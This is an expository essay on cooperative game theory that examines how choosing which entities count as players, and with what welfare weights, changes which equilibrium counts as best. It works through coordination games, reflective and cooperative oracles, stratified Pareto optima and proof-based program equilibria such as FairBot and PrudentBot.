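# Who counts as an agent, and how much: two open choices in judging cooperative equilibria

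## The two choices behind "a better equilibrium"

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. A game is a model of such a situation. It consists of a list of players, the choices open to each, and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Many games have several stable outcomes, called equilibria, and some of these can be much worse than others. Theories of cooperation in economics, moral philosophy and decision theory hold that players who can cooperate should end up at one of the better ones. A cooperative equilibrium, in the broad sense, is a stable outcome that cooperating players should prefer to the other stable outcomes.

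Calling one equilibrium better than another requires a standard, and setting that standard involves two choices. The first is which entities to count as players. Whoever builds the model can make an agent, meaning an entity that chooses in pursuit of goals, a player, group it with others or leave it in the background. The second is how much each player's utility counts when the utilities are added up. The number that multiplies a player's utility is called a welfare weight. The theories usually leave both choices open. A game with two people and two options is enough to show how much they affect which equilibrium counts as better.

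### Ann and Bo

Ann and Bo each pick one of two conventions, X or Y, without seeing the other's pick. Suppose they are colleagues choosing a file format. They need to use the same one, but X suits Ann's work and Y suits Bo's. In each cell below, Ann's utility comes first.

| | Bo picks X | Bo picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann picks X** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann picks Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* give two names for games of this kind: "conflictual coordination game" and the older "Battle of the Sexes", after a couple who want to do something together but disagree about what.

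A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. With both at X, Ann would fall from 8 to 0 by switching alone, and Bo from 2 to 0. With both at Y they would fall from 3 and 5 to 0. So X and Y are both Nash equilibria. (In a third one both players randomize, Ann picking X five times in seven and Bo three times in eleven. They mismatch so often that it is worth only about 2.2 to Ann and 1.4 to Bo, which is less than either convention gives them.)

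Neither stability nor the usual next test, Pareto optimality, separates X from Y. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one listed player better off and none worse off, and an outcome is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Ann loses 5 in going from X to Y, and Bo loses 3 in going back, so neither move is a Pareto improvement. No other outcome is a Pareto improvement on X or Y either, since Ann does best under X and Bo does best under Y, so both conventions are Pareto optimal.

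The set of all Pareto optimal outcomes is the Pareto frontier. If Ann and Bo can only choose separately, the frontier here has two points. If they can toss a coin that both see, it becomes the straight line from (8, 2) to (3, 5), with one point for each bias of the coin. A fair coin gives Ann 5.5 and Bo 3.5 on average. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, suggests a fair coin toss for a similar game and points out that it needs no referee. Each player tosses a coin, and whether the two coins agree determines which convention both will use. This is an attractive solution, though a coin with any other bias would also be Pareto optimal.

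The Pareto test already depends on the list of players. If we listed only Ann as a player and treated Bo's picks as part of the surroundings, a move from Y to X would be a Pareto improvement, because Ann gains by it.

### Adding the payoffs

A simple way to break the deadlock is to add the two values in each case. X gives 8 + 2 = 10 and Y gives 3 + 5 = 8, so X is better by 2.

Now suppose that "Bo" was really two people, Bo and Cy, whom the model had treated as one. Each gets Bo's payoffs from the table, and all three must match or everyone gets nothing. X and Y are still Nash equilibria and still Pareto optimal. But the total payoff is now 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 for X and 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 for Y, so Y is better. The ranking changed because the model counts one more person, even though nobody's preferences changed.

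The same reversal can be produced without Cy. Keep two players and multiply Bo's utility by a welfare weight *w*, leaving Ann's weight at 1. The totals are then 8 + 2*w* for X and 3 + 5*w* for Y, so Y has the larger total whenever *w* is above 5/3. A weight of 2 gives the same totals as the three-player game, 12 and 13. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the modeller counted Bo twice or gave Bo double weight, which makes the two choices hard to discuss separately. An argument that every player should have equal weight settles very little while the list of players is still open, because a modeller who wants Y can get it by splitting Bo into two players.

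A fair coin does not avoid this problem either. It gives Ann's favourite and Bo's favourite an equal chance, which looks even-handed with two players. But if Cy is also on the list, giving each player one chance makes Y twice as likely as X.

### What an 8 and a 2 mean

All of this adds Ann's numbers to Bo's, but the sum may not mean anything. The numbers in a utility function come from an agent's preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard construction, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts with a worst and a best outcome. The position of any other outcome on the scale between them is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

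Ann's best outcome is X and her worst is a mismatch. Her 3 for Y means that she is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a 3/8 chance of X and a 5/8 chance of a mismatch. Bo's 2 for X means that he is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 2/5 chance of Y and a 3/5 chance of a mismatch. The table contains no other information about either of them. Whoever writes down the numbers chooses the scale's zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *a·u* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*.

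The choice of zero doesn't affect which convention has the higher sum. Adding 100 to each of Bo's numbers makes the totals 110 and 108, and X is still ahead by 2. But changing the unit can reverse the ranking. Doubling Bo's numbers, which changes nothing about Bo, makes the payoffs (8, 4) under X and (3, 10) under Y. The totals are again 12 and 13, so Y is ahead. A welfare weight therefore has no meaning until the units are fixed, and "equal weights" is as arbitrary as the units are.

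The right units can't be found from Ann's and Bo's preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holidays, and gambles over them, identically. One may love the top-ranked holiday while the other merely finds it the least bad, yet their utility functions can be the same. Comparing the two people's utilities requires a further assumption, and so does any ranking of outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, including the one in Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument for such sums. Bargaining solutions are rules that pick an outcome based on the feasible outcomes and what each player gets without a deal, and some of them don't require comparing units.

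### Why equilibria are so plentiful

Repeating the game makes the problem far larger than two equilibria and a tie. Suppose Ann and Bo play every day with no end date, and each cares about the average payoff over time. Each has a minimax value, the lowest payoff the other can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. This value is 24/11 for Ann, about 2.2, and 10/7 for Bo, about 1.4. According to the version of the folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), any feasible combination of average payoffs above the minimax values can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future.

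In the proof, everyone follows a plan that yields the chosen average payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax value from then on, and a patient player loses more from this than the departure gained. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that with two players the result holds even if carrying out the punishment must be in the punisher's own interest.

For Ann and Bo, every point on the line between (8, 2) and (3, 5) therefore gives the average payoffs in some equilibrium. So does (2.5, 1.5), where both do worse than under either convention. The Pareto test rules out points like (2.5, 1.5) but none of the points on the line.

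Theorists have tried to narrow the set of equilibria. One way is to make the game long but finite and allow a small probability that a player has a specified kind of irrationality, which often leaves far fewer equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a modeller can recover the entire set by varying the kind of irrationality, however small its probability, so the selection comes from the modeller's choice of irrationality. A more recent proposal is to keep only equilibria that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high level of patience. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that the effect depends on what the players can observe. If they see each other's moves perfectly, a folk theorem still holds. If they see only a noisy public signal and have no public coin to toss, the remaining equilibria typically use only unrandomized combinations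 of moves or Nash equilibria of the single round. This shrinks the set but does not help Ann and Bo, because "always X" and "always Y" both repeat a Nash equilibrium of the single round and so both survive.

### Why cooperators need a ranking

Perhaps sufficiently good reasoners would reach the same equilibrium without anyone ranking the candidates. Updateless decision theory once raised hopes of this. An agent using it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, rather than doing what looks best given what it has just learned. A policy here is a complete plan from possible observations to actions. Such an agent coordinates well with itself across situations and can commit to cooperating with those who cooperate.

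Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who otherwise favours the approach, argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that it does not solve the problem of selecting an equilibrium once there are several agents. An updateless agent does well against an opponent who simply reacts, because it has in effect moved first, but two updateless agents cannot both move first. Each has to settle its policy without seeing the other's, which is about the worst way to coordinate. Choosing whole policies makes this harder still, because there are more policies than actions to choose from and each agent has a motive to commit early, with less thought, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

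Agents might instead learn about each other through repeated play, real or imagined. The folk theorem then applies, which leaves too many equilibria. A veil of ignorance, behind which everyone chooses without knowing their own position, helps only if everyone is behind the same veil, and Demski sees no reason why agents who have set aside what they know should construct identical ones. Demski admits that much of this is intuition rather than proof. One commenter replied that games with several players have no best player, though theorists can and should still try to improve on the updateless theory. Another said there is no best player because, when a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on whom one is facing. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but still wanted a theory of games as satisfying as the theory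 for one person, which at least identifies the best option given that person's uncertainty.

People disagree about how much to demand of such a theory. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy doubted that we should expect every group of good agents to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, and thought a Nash equilibrium was a more reasonable expectation in general. Demski answered that one could reasonably ask for an algorithm that reaches Pareto optimal outcomes with others using the same algorithm. Even that is not enough for Ann and Bo, because X and Y are both Pareto optimal and the algorithm still has to arrive at one of them.

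Simple moral reasoning does not settle the choice either. Istrate discusses Kantian equilibria, in which each agent asks what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same way, and finds that nobody would gain. Neither X nor Y is such an equilibrium for Ann and Bo, because Bo would gain if both changed from X to Y, and Ann would gain if both changed back. Even agents with a common aim can fail to coordinate. Istrate gives a game with two equally good joint outcomes, in which the players get the worst results the game allows if each aims at a different one.

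Sometimes people coordinate on an option because it stands out, which makes it a focal point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing how much focal points matter when there are many equilibria. Salience can explain why people chose an option, but theories of cooperation also need a reason to think that option is better, which salience doesn't provide.

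Ranking the outcomes would lead Ann and Bo to write the same thing on their slips only if they used the same ranking. Suppose both sincerely want the outcome with the highest total payoff. Ann adds up the payoffs for two players and writes X. Bo also includes Cy's payoff and writes Y. Their slips don't match, so everyone gets nothing.

### A narrower "cooperative equilibrium"

*Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2014) defines a cooperative equilibrium in two-player games as a combination of strategies from which neither player has reason to deviate. A player may have no reason to deviate because they would do no better once the other player responded optimally, or because deviating would leave the other player worse off whatever the response, and that player could punish them. A cooperative equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, since mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma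 qualifies. It also need not be better than the alternatives, since X and Y both qualify.

Rong and Halpern have a second concept that does select between the outcomes, the maximum perfect cooperative equilibrium. It starts from the best payoff each player can get when the other responds optimally, which is 8 for Ann and 5 for Bo, and selects the outcome where the largest shortfall from those payoffs is smallest. X leaves Bo 3 short and Y leaves Ann 5 short, so it selects X. But this compares a shortfall on Bo's scale with one on Ann's, so the selection can depend on the units. If the units are set so that Y pays each player 1, Bo's shortfall at X is 3/5 and Ann's at Y is 5/3, which again selects X. If they are set so that X pays each player 1, Bo's shortfall at X is 3/2 and Ann's at Y is 5/8, which selects Y. In the original units, the selection changes once Bo's payoffs are multiplied by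 more than 5/3, the same threshold as for the sums.

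## Bystanders: if every preference counts, every outcome is optimal

The Pareto test is even more sensitive to the list of players than adding up payoffs is, though it might seem safer because it never compares Ann's units with Bo's. A change fails the test if any listed player would lose by it. So if the list includes someone who has no influence on the game but dislikes whatever the others like, every change the others would welcome fails.

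This problem came up in research on cooperation between computer programs that can predict each other. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduced the project, joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The project built on an earlier idea, the reflective oracle.

### Programs that predict one another

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) objected to game theory's reliance on a list of players, since in the real world players "are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". They wanted a theory in which an agent models its whole environment as one program, with any other agents as ordinary parts of it.

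The obstacle is mutual prediction. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, each run contains another run, so neither finishes. A definite prediction would fail anyway, because whichever player was about to lose would switch.

A reflective oracle gets around this. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which removes the paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will output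 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

An agent with two actions can choose between them by asking a reflective oracle one question. Suppose the agent's utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the expected utilities of the two actions. The agent describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2 and asks whether that probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who all choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. So the equilibria are the sets of predictions that stay true when everyone acts on them, and choosing an oracle means choosing an equilibrium.

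In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a program can approximate a suitable reflective oracle. Its guesses converge on the right answers, though it cannot compute how close they are at any point. They used this to construct agents that start out knowing neither the game nor the others' strategies and still converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

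A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. Each program has a utility function, which Garrabrant suggests could be written in a comment in its source code. The programs still run exactly as written and the oracle's answers are still true, because the Pareto test only selects among consistent sets of predictions.

The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating lowers a prisoner's own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If Prisoner 1 cooperates with probability *p* and Prisoner 2 with probability *q*, their utilities are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. Ordinary utility maximizers both defect and get 0, although mutual cooperation would give them 1 each. If each prisoner's program instead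 cooperates with the same probability as the other, every outcome with *p* = *q* is consistent, and each prisoner gets *p*. The only Pareto optimum among these outcomes is *p* = *q* = 1, so a cooperative oracle leads both to cooperate.

The *Cooperative Oracles* post on bargaining generalizes this. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Prisoner 1's could be every outcome with *p* ≤ *q*, since Prisoner 2 then gets no more than Prisoner 1. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that puts the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must vary continuously enough for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in everyone's fair set, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimum among such outcomes.

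If several outcomes are Pareto optimal, the procedure picks one arbitrarily. Suppose Prisoner 2 accepts only outcomes in which it cooperates for certain. Prisoner 1 then finds every *p* acceptable, and every *p* from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, so the procedure could pick any of them. Similarly, if Ann and Bo each pick whichever convention the other is more likely to pick, one cooperative oracle leads them to X and another to Y. Their picks match because they consult the same oracle, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one oracle to the other.

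### A jailer with no choices

Now add a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as much time as possible and cannot do anything about it. The jailer's utility is minus the sum of theirs, which comes to −(*p* + *q*). When both prisoners cooperate with the same probability, the utilities are:

| Probability of cooperating | Prisoner 1 | Prisoner 2 | Jailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
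| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Moving down the table makes the jailer worse off, and moving up makes the prisoners worse off. Every row is therefore Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. Outcomes in which *p* and *q* differ are also Pareto optimal, because the three utilities always add up to zero and a Pareto improvement would have to raise their total.

Giving the jailer less weight does not help, because the Pareto test has no weights and depends only on whose preferences are included. Weights would matter if we added the utilities up. If both prisoners cooperate with probability *x* and the jailer's welfare weight is *w*, the total is 2*x*(1 − *w*), so mutual cooperation is best as long as *w* is below 1.

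In a two-person game, a modeller would leave the jailer out. Garrabrant's team could not, because their theory covers all programs that can use the oracle, and for every program with a given utility function there is another with the opposite one. Any change that raises one program's utility lowers its opposite's, so no change is a Pareto improvement and every outcome of every game is optimal. The same argument applies to any theory that counts every possible utility function, whether or not it involves computers.

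### Leaving out those on whom nobody depends

The *Cooperative Oracles* post on stratified optima proposes to decide who counts by who depends on whom. Each player names the players it depends on, and only their actions may affect its utility or its view of which outcomes are fair. The two prisoners depend on each other. The jailer depends on both, since their choices determine the jail time, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

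If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A also depends on C, which puts the players in an order. A player counts as upstream of itself and of every player that depends on it, directly or through a chain. Each prisoner is upstream of both prisoners and the jailer, while the jailer is upstream only of itself.

A change from one outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a given player if it meets three conditions:

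1. The given player gains.
2. No player upstream of the given player loses.
3. Every player who does not depend on the given player acts as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if there is no such improvement for anyone.

Suppose both prisoners switch from cooperating half the time to cooperating fully. Prisoner 1 gains, and neither of the players upstream of Prisoner 1, who are the two prisoners, loses. The third condition restricts nobody, because all three players depend on Prisoner 1. The jailer loses, but no condition protects a player who depends on Prisoner 1 without being upstream. So the change is an improvement for Prisoner 1, and cooperating half the time is not stratified Pareto optimal. The same reasoning eliminates every outcome on the line *p* = *q* except full cooperation.

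The jailer cannot overturn full cooperation either. A stratified improvement for the jailer would have to leave both prisoners' actions unchanged, since neither depends on the jailer, and that leaves nothing to change.

The third condition matters because a single oracle serves every game. Without that condition, a change that helped the players of one game could count as an improvement even if the result in an unrelated game got worse.

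Under this definition, a bystander's preferences cannot even break a tie. Suppose Cy only watches Ann and Bo, and would much prefer them to use Y. X and Y are both still stratified Pareto optimal, because the definition excludes improvements for Cy that change what Ann or Bo does. That may be right for a theory of what Ann and Bo can agree on, but whether powerless beings should count morally is a separate question.

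With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. To prove this, we sort the players into groups whose members all depend on one another. At least one group depends on nobody outside it. We choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal for that group and that all its members find fair, and hold their actions fixed. We then do the same for a group that depends only on itself and on players whose actions are already fixed, and repeat this until no group is left. In the example, the prisoners settle on cooperation first, and the jailer comes last, with nothing to decide. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) describes a similar method for solving games, which groups mutually dependent decisions and works through the groups by backward induction.

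### Chains with no first player

The proof needs a group to start from, and with infinitely many players there may not be one. The *Cooperative Oracles* post gives an example with one player for every integer, including the negative ones. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, which is also its utility. A player finds an outcome fair if its number is half its predecessor's, or if its predecessor's number is 0. Each player therefore depends on all the players before it.

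Only two kinds of outcome are fair to everyone. Either all the numbers are 0, or some player is the first with a positive number and each later player has half the number of the one before. The halving cannot go back forever, because the numbers would eventually exceed 1. Suppose player 0 is the first and picks 1, so that the numbers from there on are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If player −1 picks 1 instead of 0, player 0 drops to 1/2 and every later number also halves. Player −1 gains, everyone upstream stays at 0, and all the losers are downstream, so this is a stratified improvement for player −1. Player −2 could then do the same, as could every player before that, so no outcome is stratified Pareto optimal for everyone.

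To fix this, the post weakens the requirement. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if outcomes arbitrarily close to it are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. Some outcome always meets this weaker requirement for all players at once, even if there are infinitely many. The proof shows that a suitable outcome exists for any finite set of players, then uses a compactness argument to extend this to the infinite set.

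In the chain, the only outcome that qualifies for every player is the one in which everybody picks 0, which gives every player the lowest possible utility. Suppose the first positive number is a 1 at player −100. Player 0 then has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and cannot improve on it, because each number has to be half of its predecessor's. Moving that 1 further back brings player 0's number as close to 0 as we like. The post's defence of the requirement is that the players have only continuous access to one another's behaviour, so an outcome should fail only if someone can point to an improvement in a continuous way. Even so, the test guarantees that an optimal outcome exists but can select the worst outcome for everyone, which is a serious drawback, though one that doesn't arise in games with finitely many players.

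Extending these results from games to actual oracles required the further assumption that each player's strategy varies continuously with what the others do. Exact utility maximizers violate it. In Matching Pennies, the best response jumps from heads to tails as the other player's probability of heads passes one half. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* explains why the assumption is hard to drop. An oracle may randomize when a probability is exactly at the threshold, but different oracles don't always supply all the mixtures of responses that Kakutani's theorem needs. One program in the post asks the oracle about a fair coin and chooses among three moves based on the answers. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program plays the moves with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If the oracle always says yes, the program plays the first move every time. No oracle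 produces the mixture halfway between these, 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%.

### A jailer with one tiny choice

A reader of the *Cooperative Oracles* post on stratified optima pointed out that a tiny change brings the original problem back. Suppose the jailer gives 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one of the prisoners and chooses which one. Each prisoner's utility now depends slightly on what the jailer does, so the jailer is upstream of both. All three players depend on one another and form a single group. The jailer's utility is still minus the sum of the prisoners' utilities, so no change can help one of the three without hurting another. Every outcome with *p* = *q* is stratified Pareto optimal again, including mutual defection. The reader thought that the prisoners should still ignore the jailer.

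Garrabrant agreed, called better notions of dependency the most interesting direction for future work, and said the team had not worked out how to deal with the problem.

The way oracles track dependence makes this problem worse. In the version for programs, one program depends on another if it asks the oracle about the other's output. Garrabrant called this a "clunky syntactic notion". If Prisoner 1's program asks about the jailer and then ignores the answer, the jailer is still upstream of Prisoner 1, and every outcome is optimal again. A program can also hide a dependence by running another program directly instead of asking the oracle about it, at least when the other program does not depend on the first. We could avoid both problems by checking whether one program's output varies with the other's, but the 10⁻¹⁰ jailer would still count because that jailer affects the prisoners' utilities.

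Garrabrant planned a fifth part of the series, on alternative notions of dependency, but stopped writing because a coauthor was turning the work into a formal paper. A few years later, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni asked in the comments whether the paper existed. Garrabrant pointed to a 2018 post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, and did not intend to return to the subject. The version in that post has the same all-or-nothing dependence.

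More recent work with reflective oracles has taken other routes. Wyeth and colleagues aim for Nash equilibrium, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gets cooperation between two copies of the same agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Because each agent maximizes only its own expected utility, this approach ignores a jailer's preferences and avoids having to decide whose preferences count. However, it relies on the agents being similar, which the Pareto approach did not.

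### How much dependence is enough

Another comment on *Cooperative Oracles* suggested measuring dependence by degree. Player *i*'s dependence on player *j* would be the largest swing *j* can cause in *i*'s utility, meaning the highest value *j*'s actions can give it minus the lowest. In the jailer example, Prisoner 2 can swing Prisoner 1's utility by 2, while the jailer can swing it by only 10⁻¹⁰. This difference explains why the prisoners should ignore the jailer.

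Game theorists already use a measure of this kind. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) studies games in which no player can change another's payoff by more than some small amount. It proves that if this amount is small enough relative to the number of players and strategies, the game has an approximate equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Azrieli and Shmaya use the bound to show that equilibria exist, but Garrabrant's problem is to decide who belongs on the list.

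For that purpose, the proposal leaves several things open. Whether a swing of 10⁻¹⁰ is small depends on the unit of Prisoner 1's utility. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) deals with this by assuming that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. To judge dependence, it would be enough to compare swings in the same player's utility, since their ratio is the same in any unit. For example, Prisoner 2's influence on Prisoner 1 is 20 billion times the jailer's.

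A cut-off would still be arbitrary, and small influences can add up. Ten billion jailers who each control 10⁻¹⁰ units of Prisoner 1's utility together control a full unit, as much as Prisoner 1 gives up by cooperating, yet a cut-off could exclude all of them. The simplest result in *Lipschitz Games* allows for this by lowering the permitted influence per player as the number of players grows.

The Pareto test also can't count a player partially, since a player who loses either blocks a change or doesn't. We could instead use the swing as a welfare weight, giving the prisoners a weight of 1 and the jailer a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, and choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The prisoners would then cooperate. But multiplying the jailer's utility function by a hundred billion would make mutual defection best again. We would have replaced the question of who is on the list with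 a question about weights, which has the same problem of units as the case of Ann and Bo.

Another suggestion in the comments on *Cooperative Oracles* was to require outcomes to be "coalition-stable", meaning that no group of players can make its members better off by acting together, whatever everyone else does. The reply was that this is essentially the core, a standard concept for games in which players form coalitions. The requirement rules out defection in the 10⁻¹⁰ jailer example, because the prisoners can jointly switch to cooperation and get at least 1 each, and the jailer cannot stop them. The jailer has no comparable threat against cooperation. But in some games no outcome is coalition-stable. If three people divide a dollar by majority vote, two of them can always vote for a division that gives them both more.

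### Eliminating outcomes one at a time

Even with a settled list of players, someone has to find the Pareto optimal equilibrium. *Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure in which the players find it themselves by taking turns ruling out outcomes. The procedure divides the space of strategy combinations into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at the cell's centre, with ties broken so that any Pareto improvement ranks higher. A player rules out a cell by adopting a strategy under which it would never accept any point in that cell.

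In each round, a random draw divides the cells already ruled out among the players. Each player must choose a strategy that rules out its assigned cells, and may also rule out others, starting from the bottom of its own ranking. The draw is needed because a player can rule out a cell only if it has another strategy to play, and reassigning some of its cells to other players can free it to rule out its least favourite. The post proves that as long as two cells remain, some assignment allows a player to remove another one, so the procedure never gets permanently stuck. The last cell is Pareto optimal among the cells, because everyone would rank a Pareto improvement higher, so nobody would have removed the improvement while the last cell was still available to remove.

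A commenter found a flaw in the step from cells to outcomes. Suppose three players get utilities of 2, 2 and 3 at the centre of one cell, and 100, 100 and 2.9999999 at the centre of another. Neither centre is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the procedure may end at the first. Yet right beside the second cell there may be a point that gives the players 100, 100 and 3, which is a Pareto improvement on the first centre. Smaller cells do not reliably fix this. The post's author proposed a weaker guarantee, that no available outcome would make every player better off by more than some small amount. That guarantee still permits the outcome with 2, 2 and 3, because the third player gains nothing from the alternative, so one nearly indifferent player can leave each of the others 98 worse off.

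This procedure ignores a powerless jailer without needing any definition of dependence. The jailer has only one strategy and so cannot refuse a cell. Only the prisoners can remove cells, and they will not end at a cell if both prefer another that remains. But once the jailer decides who gets the 10⁻¹⁰, the jailer has two strategies and, with the right assignments, can rule out cells in which the prisoners cooperate. The guarantee of Pareto optimality then no longer excludes mutual defection.

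## Telling an agent from its environment

So far we have taken the list of players as given, as game theory usually does. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* assumes that every agent has its own utility and acts to maximize it. Whatever does not act strategically goes into nature, a special agent with no preferences. Once we recognize a non-agent, we therefore know where it belongs in the model. Recognizing it is harder, and a mistake can change which outcome looks best.

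### A rock that cooperates

The essay *Pavlov Generalizes* illustrates the difficulty with a rock that has "I cooperate" engraved on it. Suppose the rock takes Prisoner 2's place in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where cooperating costs a prisoner 1 and gives the other 2. Prisoner 1 gets 1 by cooperating with the rock and 2 by defecting. The rock has no use for anything it receives, so Prisoner 1 should defect. But a modeller who lists the rock as a player, with an ordinary prisoner's utility function, may conclude that Prisoner 1 should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives a total of 2, while defecting gives Prisoner 1 2 and the rock −1, for a total of 1.

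Strategies that answer cooperation with cooperation make this mistake. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, copies the other player's previous move, so it cooperates with the rock forever. NicerBot, a program described in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, applies a similar idea to a single round by cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the one it expects of the other player. Two NicerBots must both cooperate for certain, because each goes slightly higher than the other, whereas the prisoners' matching programs could settle at any shared probability. But the rock is also certain to cooperate, so NicerBot cooperates with it too.

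### Cooperating on proof

Programs that can read each other's source code can be more selective. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) starts with a simple program, IsMeBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two IsMeBots cooperate, and neither side could gain by submitting a different program. IsMeBot defects against the rock, but it also defects against a copy of itself that differs by a single comment, so it excludes far too many potential partners.

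FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), instead searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If S is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so it proves S, and the two programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

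FairBot still cooperates with the rock, because it can easily prove that a rock engraved "I cooperate" will cooperate. Other programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) have the same weakness. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, which is trivially true of the rock.

PrudentBot, also from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the condition that it must find a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The rock fails this condition, but FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet it, so PrudentBot cooperates with both and defects against the rock.

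PrudentBot's second condition checks whether the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it faces, not whether the opponent has preferences. A saint who cooperates with everyone would fail this check just as the rock does, so PrudentBot would exploit the saint even though the saint has something to lose.

Proof-based programs can also misclassify a weaker reasoner as a rock. *Yet More Modal Combat* describes a program that has a weak and a strong proof system and defects if the weak one can prove that the opponent will cooperate. The two systems can use the same axioms, with the strong one searching much longer proofs. Whether the program treats an opponent as a rock therefore depends on how much it can predict with its weak system.

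*Pavlov Generalizes* connects this to a known puzzle, Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor with modest computing power cooperates only if it expects a much more powerful agent to cooperate. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it treats the predictor's move as fixed and defects. The predictor foresees this and defects too, so both miss the gains from cooperation.

### Learning without a list

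In repeated games, players can avoid having to tell agents from their environment. The essay points out that outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat has to find the other agents in its surroundings, work out what they value, decide which moves count as cooperation and check whether the others made them. A player using Pavlov, a rival strategy, needs to know only its own payoffs. It repeats its last move if the payoff was good and changes it otherwise.

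In our Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Pavlov treats payoffs of 1 and 2 as good and payoffs of 0 and −1 as bad. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, it gets 2 and defects again, while the other gets −1 and switches to defection. Both then get 0, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Against the rock, a Pavlov player that defects once, by accident or as an experiment, gets 2 and keeps defecting, so it takes advantage of the rock without having to recognize that it is a rock.

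Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, gave a similar rule for games in general. One of their applications is a wind farm, where each turbine's setting affects the wind reaching the others in ways engineers understand poorly. The aim is to maximize the turbines' total power, even though they cannot observe one another's settings.

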